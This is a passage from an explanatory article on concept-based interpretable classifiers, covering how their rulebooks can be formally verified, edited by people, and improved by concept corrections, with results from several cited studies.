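| Neither red nor square | Not an apple | Not an apple |
| Square but not red | Not an apple | Not an apple |
| Red but not square | Apple | Apple |
| Red and square | Apple | Not an apple |

Every cell with "apple" is in a row where the object is red, so the formula proves that "apple" implies "red". It doesn't prove that "apple" implies "not square", because a red, square object is classified as "apple" when the selector picks "red".

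A counterexample shows behavior that the rulebook permits but the trained model may never produce. For example, the selector might pick the longer rule for every red square. A property that passes the check therefore holds for every input, but one that fails may still hold in practice, and the formula can't show whether it does.

The real model takes a weighted average of the rules instead of picking one, but the proof still holds when concept values are hard. The average can reach 0.5 only if at least one rule is true and stay below 0.5 only if at least one is false, so a selector that picked a single rule could have produced the same label from the same concepts.

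### Excluding a label is easier than guaranteeing it

Since the selector can pick any rule, "apple implies red" holds exactly when every rule in the rulebook implies "red". A person can check this by reading the rules one at a time. A program that tried every combination of values for the 112 bird concepts would have to check about 5 × 10^33 combinations, but each species has at most three rules to read.

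Proving that the model will give a label is harder, because the input has to satisfy every rule for that label. In the table, a red object that isn't square is certain to get the label only because both rules accept it. The rulebook for digit sums has four rules for a sum of 3, one for each pair of digits that adds up to 3, and no pair satisfies all four. So even though all the rules are correct, they don't guarantee that 1 and 2 will get the sum 3, because the selector could pick the rule for 0 and 3.

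Running the model with its side channel off would remove this difficulty. In that mode, which Debot and Marra use to measure dependence on the side channel, the memory reasoner gives a label if any of its rules is true. The selection variables disappear, and the formula becomes "the sum is 3 if and only if one of the four rules is true". A program could then prove both that 1 and 2 get a sum of 3 and that 1 and 3 don't. For the digit sums this would reduce accuracy very little, but with an incomplete concept set the model would lose the accuracy it gets from the selector.

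### The two checks on record

Debot and colleagues report two checks. They used a simple model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds for every combination of concept values the formula allows.

For the digit sums, they checked whether the model ever uses more than one positive digit per image. The property, stated for each sum and each digit, is that if the model outputs the sum and the digit is present in an image, no other digit is present in that image. The rulebook passes, which is also clear from the rules, since each one includes one positive digit per image and negates the other 18 concepts.

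The result is correct but rules out something that could hardly happen anyway. The digit encoder applies a softmax to the ten values for each image, so they add up to 1 and at most one can exceed 0.5. Rounding therefore never assigns two digits to the same image. The property would matter only if a person set a second digit to 1 by hand without clearing the original, in which case the model would output no sum.

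The same rulebook could support a more useful proof, that the model can never output two sums for one pair of images. Each rule fixes the value of all 20 concepts, so rules for different sums can't be true together. The version without the concepts for 0 and 1 lacks this guarantee, because the rule "a 3 and no other digit from 2 to 9" is used for both the sums 3 and 4, and each sum has its own selector weights.

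Their check on the celebrity faces was that "bald" implies "not wavy hair". It used a smaller model with 12 of the face concepts: five o'clock shadow, arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, bald, bangs, big lips, big nose, blond hair, blurry, brown hair, bushy eyebrows and chubby. The printed rulebook has three rules for wavy hair:

| Rule for "wavy hair" | Role of "bald" |
|---|---|
| All twelve concepts are present | Positive |
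| No five o'clock shadow, no bags under the eyes, not bald, no big nose, no bushy eyebrows, not chubby | Negative |
| No arched eyebrows, not bald, not blond, not blurry, not chubby | Negative |

Two of the rules exclude baldness, but the rule that lists all twelve concepts requires it. If the encoder detects all twelve and the selector picks that rule, the model predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Debot and colleagues set the rule aside because no one can be both bald and blond, so the rule is always false. The formula doesn't contain this fact about people, so the proof needs it as an added assumption.

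The assumption also has to hold for the encoder's outputs, because the rules run on those. The face encoder computes each concept with its own sigmoid, so the design allows "bald" and "blond" to both exceed 0.5. In practice the gap is tiny, because of the 2,048 combinations of concept values that include "bald", only the one with all twelve concepts allows wavy hair.

Bigger rulebooks can need more of these assumptions, because the rules used to reject an input don't have to make sense. In the printed part of the 37-concept rulebook, two of the four rules for wavy hair don't mention baldness. One requires blond hair. The other requires both bangs and brown hair, so the check would need the further assumption that bald people have no bangs, or no brown hair.

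### A proof can confirm a mistake

The 12-concept rulebook has more to prove. Its rules for "male" are:

- all twelve concepts are present
- no five o'clock shadow, no bags under the eyes, not bald, not blond, not blurry, no brown hair, not chubby
- not bald and not blond

Under the same assumption about bald and blond, the model never labels a face "male" if it detects the face as bald. The same is true of a face with blond hair. The proof about bald faces is as sound as the one about wavy hair, but the result is absurd as a description of men. The rules for "black hair" are more permissive. One of them requires only that the person has no arched eyebrows, isn't blond and isn't blurry. A bald person can meet these conditions, so the model can label them as having black hair.

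The rules probably include "not bald" because they describe typical examples, and the typical man in the photos isn't bald. The encoder may also have rarely detected baldness during training. The weight β was 30 for the faces, which strongly discourages rules that reject true examples, so if the encoder had detected many bald men, training should have removed "not bald" from the rules.

A person who runs only the check they had in mind would learn that the rules never label bald people as having wavy hair, but would miss the problem with men. It helps to list everything the rulebook excludes for each label and check whether each exclusion is true. If one isn't, someone can change the rule before deployment.

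### The proof starts after the encoder

All these proofs are about the concepts the encoder detects. If it misses that a person is bald, the model can still predict wavy hair without violating any proven property.

Barbiero asks his students whether they can prove that a label predictor is safe when it computes "not c1, or c2". The answer depends on what c1 and c2 mean. Suppose the formula decides when a car brakes. If c1 is a green light and c2 an ambulance, the car brakes at every light that isn't green and for every ambulance. If the meanings are swapped, the car drives on when there is an ambulance and the light isn't green. The formula and any proof about its variables are the same in both cases.

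A proof about the rulebook can still be useful when combined with a measurement of the encoder. Suppose we prove that the rules never predict wavy hair when the encoder detects baldness, and tests show that the encoder misses 10% of bald people. Then, if the test photos resemble the ones in use, the model predicts wavy hair for at most 10% of bald people. Without the proof we couldn't set this limit, because the selector could pick a rule that predicts wavy hair for anyone.

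This requires the miss rate for the concept in question, and average accuracy is a poor substitute. The memory reasoner's encoder got about 86% of the concept values right on birds, but this figure averages over all 112 concepts. Some bird features appear in only about 0.5% of the photos. An encoder that never detects such a feature is still right about it in about 99.5% of photos, but a proof that the feature excludes a species would never apply to any photo.

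In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero accepts this division of labour, arguing that checking one layer at a time keeps the problem manageable and that the step that generates the concepts needs its own verification procedure. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a partial one for medical images. It ties each concept to a region of the image, so a person can see whether the model detected the concept in the right place or relied on something that tends to occur with it. The method's accuracy was comparable to standard concept bottlenecks. Such inspection gives evidence only about the images people look at, whereas the proof about the rules covers all inputs.

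### Rules that are always true

The rulebook for restaurant reviews has seven rules for "negative" and five for "positive". Each list includes a rule with no conditions, so no combination of concepts excludes either label. A check of "positive implies that the food isn't bad" therefore fails, as does every other check of this kind, unless the property is true of all reviews. The rulebook also allows a review to be both positive and negative, since the selector could pick the rule with no conditions for both labels.

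It can't guarantee a label either, because both lists also contain a rule that no review satisfies.

Deleting the always-true rules would make the rulebook easy to check, but the model could then never label a review that mentions noise as positive or negative. A program could prove this, because the remaining rules that a real review can satisfy, three for each label, all require that the review doesn't mention noise. With the always-true rules in place, the selector alone determines the label of reviews that mention noise.

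The freedom that protects accuracy also limits what anyone can prove about the model. The proof that the memory reasoner can imitate any classifier relies on the selector being able to give either label to any input, and a model that can do this has no provable exclusions. If a model does have a provable exclusion and that exclusion is false, the model can't classify the exceptions correctly, as with the bald men. An exclusion avoids lowering accuracy only if it is true and the encoder detects the concept correctly.

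With an incomplete concept set, a good rulebook would have firm exclusions for the few properties that matter and leave the rest to the selector. The training objective rewards accuracy and typical descriptions but not this division, so the exclusions that result are a by-product.

### Soft concept values

The formula treats each concept as true or false. Debot and colleagues used these hard values in all their experiments, so their proofs apply to the models they tested. The model can also run on soft values, which lie between true and false, but then some of the guarantees fail.

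A proof that the model will give a label in some situation can be correct when condition values are rounded to true or false, but false for the soft values the model uses. For example, if a rule has twelve conditions, each with a value of 0.9, rounding makes them all true, so the rule is true. The soft model instead multiplies the twelve values and gets about 0.28. If the label needs a score of at least 0.5, the model withholds it. The values would have to average about 0.944 for the rule to pass.

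A proof that the model won't give a label still holds when the values aren't rounded, but only if the cut-off for the label is 0.5. A rule that is false after rounding has at least one condition with a value of 0.5 or less. The other factors are at most 1, so the product is at most 0.5. If every rule is false after rounding, the weighted average is also at most 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, a rule with one condition at 0.4 and the others near 1 would be enough for the label, even though the rule is false after rounding.

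Computing "and" as the minimum, as Barbiero and colleagues did for the Deep Concept Reasoner, avoids the problem because the minimum is above 0.5 exactly when every condition is. A memory reasoner that took the minimum at test time would keep both kinds of guarantee, however long its rules were.

### Checking rules between concepts

H-CMR, the hierarchical successor, has rules that predict some concepts from others. An appendix by Debot and colleagues explains how to extend the check to these rules. Each concept gets its own formula with its own selection variables, and the formulas together describe the whole model after the encoder. Debot and colleagues give the example of checking that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon".

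Suppose that every rule for "white wings" contains "not black wings", and every rule for "pigeon" contains "white wings". If the wings are black, every rule for "white wings" is false, so the model predicts that they aren't white. Then every rule for "pigeon" is false too. The proof follows the same steps as the model's calculation. H-CMR rounds each concept before another rule uses it, so the problem with long products of soft values doesn't build up from one level to the next.

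Reading the rules one at a time is no longer enough here, because the property depends on how rules at different levels combine. The bird model stores up to five rules for each of its 112 concepts, so it can have up to 560 selection variables. Checking the property at that size requires the standard verification tools that Debot and colleagues recommend.

Some of the learned rules look promising. Two of the printed rules for "black throat" are "not yellow throat" and "black upperparts, brown forehead and not yellow throat". If the other rules for "black throat" also exclude a yellow throat, the model can never predict both a black and a yellow throat. The memory reasoner has no rules between concepts, so it can guarantee such an exclusion only where the encoder makes two concepts mutually exclusive, as the softmax does for the digits.

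But training determines which concepts have rules. If "black wings" and "white wings" both end up as source concepts, the encoder predicts them directly, and there is no rule connecting them to check. H-CMR also has the memory reasoner's problem with permissive rules, at every level. A concept with the rules "black wings" and "not black wings" can be true or false for any bird.

Debot and colleagues describe the extension but do not report a check that uses it. In 2024, they wrote that they would test verification of the memory reasoner in more realistic, safety-critical domains, against actual safety specifications. No published study seems to have done this since for either model.

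## Can people edit the rules, and does correcting a concept help?

People can repair a bad rule in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner before deployment, which is called a rule intervention, because the model stores its rules. For example, they could fix the 12-concept face rulebook, which never labels a person "male" if the model detects baldness. The Deep Concept Reasoner stores no rules, so a change to the rule it writes for one photo doesn't carry over to the next.

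A person can also correct a concept value for a single input without changing the rules. Such concept interventions are possible with both reasoners but help one more than the other.

### Three ways to edit a rulebook

Debot and colleagues describe edits that a person makes while the model is still training:

- Adding a rule: an expert writes a new rule into the rulebook, and the selector learns to choose among the learned and the added rules.
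- Changing a role: the person sets a concept in an existing rule to positive, negative or irrelevant.
- Forbidding a role: the person rules out one role and lets training choose between the others. If "red" can be neither positive nor negative, it has to be irrelevant.

They describe forbidding a role as setting its raw score to 0. But the softmax turns a raw score of 0 into a positive probability, so forbidding the role requires setting the probability itself to 0. Debot and colleagues set probabilities directly when they describe similar edits for H-CMR, the hierarchical successor.

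One suggested use is counterfactual fairness, meaning a decision would be the same if the person had belonged to another group. Forbidding roles can't guarantee this. For example, a hiring model could treat "male" as irrelevant in every rule, but if its selector works from the photo, it can still pick a failing rule more often for women.

### Which edits work at once

The example rulebook for "apple" has two rules, "red and not square" and "not red and table". The table shows three edits, each with an object it might affect. The selector's weights are invented and stay the same when the rulebook changes.

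| Edit | Object | Weights of the two old rules | Score before | Score right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make "square" irrelevant in the first rule | Red, square, not on a table | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Add "not square" to the second rule | Not red, square, on a table | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Add a new rule, "not red and not square" | Not red, not square, not on a table | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

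A change to an existing rule takes effect immediately, because the selector already gives that rule some weight. A new rule has no weight, because the selector outputs one score for each rule it was built with. The third object satisfies the new rule, but the model will reject it until the selector has a score for that rule and has learned when to use it. Adding a rule therefore requires further training before deployment.

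Immediate edits can go wrong too. The selector may have rejected red toy blocks by picking the rule "red and not square", which is false for them. If a person then makes "square" irrelevant, the rule becomes "red", and the model accepts the blocks if the selector still picks it. Removing "not bald" from the rules for "male" carries the same risk, so it's safer to retrain the selector after loosening a rule. The person has to keep the edited roles fixed during retraining, or it may change them back.

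Tightening is more dependable if the person tightens every rule for the label. If all the rules for "apple" contain "not blue", the model can't call anything an apple when it detects blue, whichever rule the selector picks. This needs no training, but the model will then reject any real apple in which the encoder detects blue.

### Adding missing sums by hand

Debot and colleagues tested adding rules to a model that sums two handwritten digits. They limited the model to nine rules per label, which they considered too few to learn all of addition, and trained it for 300 epochs. Then a program compared the learned rules with the true ones. The researchers added every missing rule except one and trained the model for another 100 epochs. In every run, the model learned to use the added rules where they applied, and its own faulty rules became correct.

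One faulty rule for the sum 3 negated 16 of the 20 digit concepts, allowing only 1 or 3 in the first image and 2 or 0 in the second. It was true of 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but also of 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the selector had to avoid it for the last two pairs. After the researchers added the rule "1 and 2", the old rule became "3 and 0".

The prototype regulariser, the training term that rewards rules for describing their examples, explains why. An irrelevant concept contributes a factor of 0.5 to this term. The faulty rule has four of them, so it scores 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 on the pair 1 and 2, while the added rule scores 1. Training therefore moves that pair to the added rule. Only 3 and 0 still needs the old rule, all its concepts now have constant values, and training gives them definite roles. (The paper's appendix names 3 + 0 as the pair that moves, which must be a slip, because "1 and 2" is false for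 it.)

The limit of nine rules can't fully explain the faulty rules, because only the sum 9 needs more than nine, and the sum 3 needs just four. Perhaps the selector began using one rule for two pairs early on and never selected the others.

When allowed up to 20 rules per label, the model learned all of addition without hand-written rules, although its selector then used the concept values instead of the images. So the experiment shows that training can build on hand-written rules, but not that it needs them. The researchers also had a complete list of true rules to compare against, which nobody has for faces or restaurant reviews.

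### Rules from a decision tree

A more realistic source of rules is another learning method. Debot and colleagues trained a decision tree on the restaurant reviews, using one of the two labels and six of the 12 concepts. They put the tree's rules for a positive answer into the memory reasoner's rulebook and compared four models:

- the decision tree alone, which was the least accurate
- the memory reasoner with only the tree's rules, which was more accurate than the tree
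- the memory reasoner with the tree's rules and 15 learnable ones, which was more accurate again
- the memory reasoner with 15 learnable rules and none from the tree, which was about as accurate as the previous one

Both models in the second result have the same rules. An input follows only one path through a tree, so at most one of the tree's rules is true of it. The selector can accept the review by picking that rule or reject it by picking any other. If none of the rules is true, it can only reject. With the same concept values, the improvement must therefore come from rejecting reviews that the tree wrongly accepts.

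The last two results show that the tree's rules did no harm but didn't improve accuracy either. The comparison doesn't measure how often the selector picked them. An expert's rule could go unused, so anyone who adds one should check how often the selector chooses it.

### Correcting every digit

To test concept interventions, Debot and colleagues replaced all the predicted concepts in the digit-sum task with the true ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model predicted the right sum.

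| Model | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on concept values | 97.41 | 100.0 | All |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44 | 94.68 | 30% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 94.11 | 37% |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 97.25 | 100.0 | All |

The memory reasoner got its perfect score in its easiest setting, where the selector received only concept values. The selector probably received the corrected values too, since it would otherwise have kept choosing rules for the misread digits.

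A selector that works from the images could do worse. Suppose the model misreads 1 and 2 as 7 and 2. Those digits don't add up to 3, so for the sum 3 its selector may pick the rule "0 and 3", which is false. Correcting the digits makes the rule "1 and 2" true, but that rule has almost no weight, so the model still rejects the sum 3. Debot and colleagues left a fuller study of concept interventions to future work.

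The Deep Concept Reasoner has this problem with every label, because it writes rules from embeddings that may not change when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the fruit in the earlier banana photo is really a grapefruit. Correcting "round" from 0.2 to 1 correctly lowers the score for "banana" to 0.1.

After the correction, the model should predict "grapefruit". But the networks for "grapefruit" generated their rule from embeddings of something that looked like a banana, so the rule may be "round and not yellow", which rejects bananas. In that case, the correction makes "round" true but "not yellow" is still false, so the score stays at about 0.2 and the model recognises neither fruit.

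Replacing the embedding of "round" as well may not be enough, because the polarity of "yellow" depends only on its own embedding. That embedding was computed from the same photo and can still wrongly indicate a banana.

The reasoner in the 2024 test seems to have had no concept embedding module, so the corrections probably left its rules unchanged. In 2023, Barbiero and colleagues inverted concept values to find out what would flip a prediction, but they didn't test whether correcting mistaken concepts makes the labels more accurate.

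### Corrections that spread

In both reasoners, correcting one concept leaves the other concept values unchanged. But H-CMR predicts some concepts from others, so correcting one can change others. In the earlier driving example, if the encoder has missed a pedestrian, setting "pedestrian present" to 1 can make "danger in front" true, which can change "press the brakes".

The selector receives the corrected value and one of two vectors for the concept, depending on whether the concept is present. A correction therefore also swaps the vector.

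Debot and colleagues corrected more and more concepts on birds, digits, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic task, and compared H-CMR with a neural network that predicts each concept separately, the Causal Concept Graph Model, and the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model, which models concepts jointly. The order of corrections affected the ranking:

| Order of corrections | Result for H-CMR |
|---|---|
| Following its learned graph | Far ahead of the separate network, level with or ahead of the other two |
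| Most uncertain concept first | Ahead of all three, except on the synthetic task |
| Random, on birds | Ahead of the separate network and the Causal Concept Graph Model, behind the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model |

They plot these results as curves but don't give the accuracies as numbers. The curves show concept accuracy, not label accuracy. Some of the rise is automatic because corrected concepts count as correct. They therefore also measured the change on concepts that nobody had corrected.

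When correcting one concept changes others, it can also spread a mistake. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) point out this risk for any model that predicts concepts jointly in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. Their model compares parts of an image with learned example images, called prototypes, and takes its concept values from the best match. Correcting one concept can rule out every prototype that disagrees with it, which changes other concepts. Spreading corrections this way worked better than correcting concepts separately on birds, whose features are strongly related, and worse on celebrity faces.

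People can also edit the same model's concepts after training. Colamonaco and colleagues trained it on pairs of coloured digits with deliberately noisy concept labels, so some prototypes had the wrong concepts. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Editing a rule can't fix such errors, because the rules run on the concepts the encoder detects.

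### Giving H-CMR rules it doesn't have to learn

People can also shape H-CMR's graph of concepts during training. Debot and colleagues call this a model intervention. People can make a concept a source, which the encoder predicts directly, or stop other concepts from depending on a particular concept. They can also forbid one concept from appearing in another's rules, fix the order of the concepts, or write complete rules.

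For the digit sums, the researchers supplied rules that define 18 concepts in terms of 10 others and set those 10 as the source concepts. They then trained with labels for only some of the concepts. When H-CMR had the rules, it remained highly accurate with few labels.

If the model predicts the 10 source concepts correctly, the given rules also get the other 18 right. If an example has a label for only one of those 18, the error passes back through the rules and trains the source concepts. Both benefits depend on having correct rules in advance.

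### When people make the corrections

All the corrections so far came from the dataset's annotations, and some studies apply them only where the model is wrong. In practice, a doctor doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong. *NeRD* (2026) presents a model that diagnoses skin disease by writing out a chain of concepts. Its researchers corrected 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. With about 2.3 corrections per case, accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, but it couldn't have fallen, because every corrected case was already misdiagnosed. Vemuri and colleagues reported that correcting logic gates worked better than correcting single concepts, but they also intervened only on misclassified birds.

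In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people decide which concepts to correct. They tested only standard concept bottlenecks. In one study, 12 participants with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten images with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven participants made 93 interventions, of which only 14 changed the model's label. Participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.46).

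In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with suggestions from a model. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did so, 243 times in all. Furby and colleagues again found no significant gain when they compared these 23 with people who couldn't intervene (p = 0.27) or with those who could but didn't (p = 0.195). The samples are small, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. People also chose whether to intervene, so the groups may have differed in skill.

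The quality of the model seems to matter. Among players who saw concepts and sliders but no heat maps, the scores were:

| Model | Players who intervened | Players who could but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (98.9% of moves right in testing) | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Inaccurate (81.3% right) | 84.3% | 75.7% |

Agreement between players and the model was higher in moves with interventions (86.7%) than in the others (77.1%). Furby and colleagues warn that people may trust the model too much as a result.

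In most conditions, people's changes made the concept values more accurate, but the model's own label accuracy mostly didn't improve. The researchers conclude that the models weighed concepts differently from people. A visible rule might help, because someone who sees "yellow and not round" knows that correcting "soft" won't change the label unless it also changes the rule. Nobody seems to have tested this with people.

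### When corrections help and when they hurt

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied corrections on synthetic data, where they knew the true rule and could change one condition at a time. They tested standard concept bottlenecks, concept embedding models and two probabilistic designs, ProbCBM and ECBM, but neither of the logic reasoners.

One task is to sort pictures of robots into two fictional types by their body parts. A network without concepts got 88% right. The table shows accuracy before and after correcting all uncertain concepts, for three sources of corrections. The simulated expert is right about each concept 80% of the time.

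| Model and concept set | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, right concepts | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Embedding model, right concepts | 84.2 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| Bottleneck, concepts listed from a sample | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Embedding model, concepts listed from a sample | 85.8 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
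| Embedding model, concepts from a language model | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

When the bottleneck model has the right concepts, setting their values to the true ones makes it more accurate than the opaque network. Corrections don't achieve this with concepts that people would list from a sample of robots, because the sample lacks some foot shapes that 40% of the test robots have, and correcting values can't add a missing concept.

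When correctors make mistakes, correcting more concepts can be worse than correcting fewer. The simulated expert raised the accuracy of the bottleneck with the right concepts to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting all the uncertain ones. The language model, like the simulated expert, was right about 80% of the time overall, but it guessed on whether the robot has knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. On average, the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from correcting with true values, while the simulated expert achieved 42%.

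The bottleneck's accuracy dropped from 72.7% to 64.1% even though every correction was true. Skirzyński and colleagues traced the drop to leakage, meaning that the label predictor had relied on information in the soft concept values, which any intervention erased. When they replaced the concept values with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy fell by a similar amount. The rules of a memory reasoner with hard values contain no such information, so interventions can't erase it there.

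Another task, checking Sudoku boards, comes closer to logic rules. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are correct, so the label is a conjunction of 27 concepts. The models could leave boards to a human, but had to be right on 99% of those they labelled. On blurry images, the bottleneck labelled 58.8% of boards by itself, 70.6% after a person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board, and 88.5% after the person checked all the concepts. The network without concepts labelled 4.3%. After subtracting the work of checking, though, the work saved was 66.6% whether the person checked up to three concepts or all of them.

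The benchmark also shows that an edit can remove most of the benefit of corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the bottleneck's weight for "has knees" to be zero or higher, as a practitioner might, though the true weight is negative. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before corrections, the edit improved accuracy on test robots, because the model no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the edit. Forbidding a concept from playing a certain role in a rulebook could have the same effect, since correcting a concept can't change the output of a rule that ignores it.
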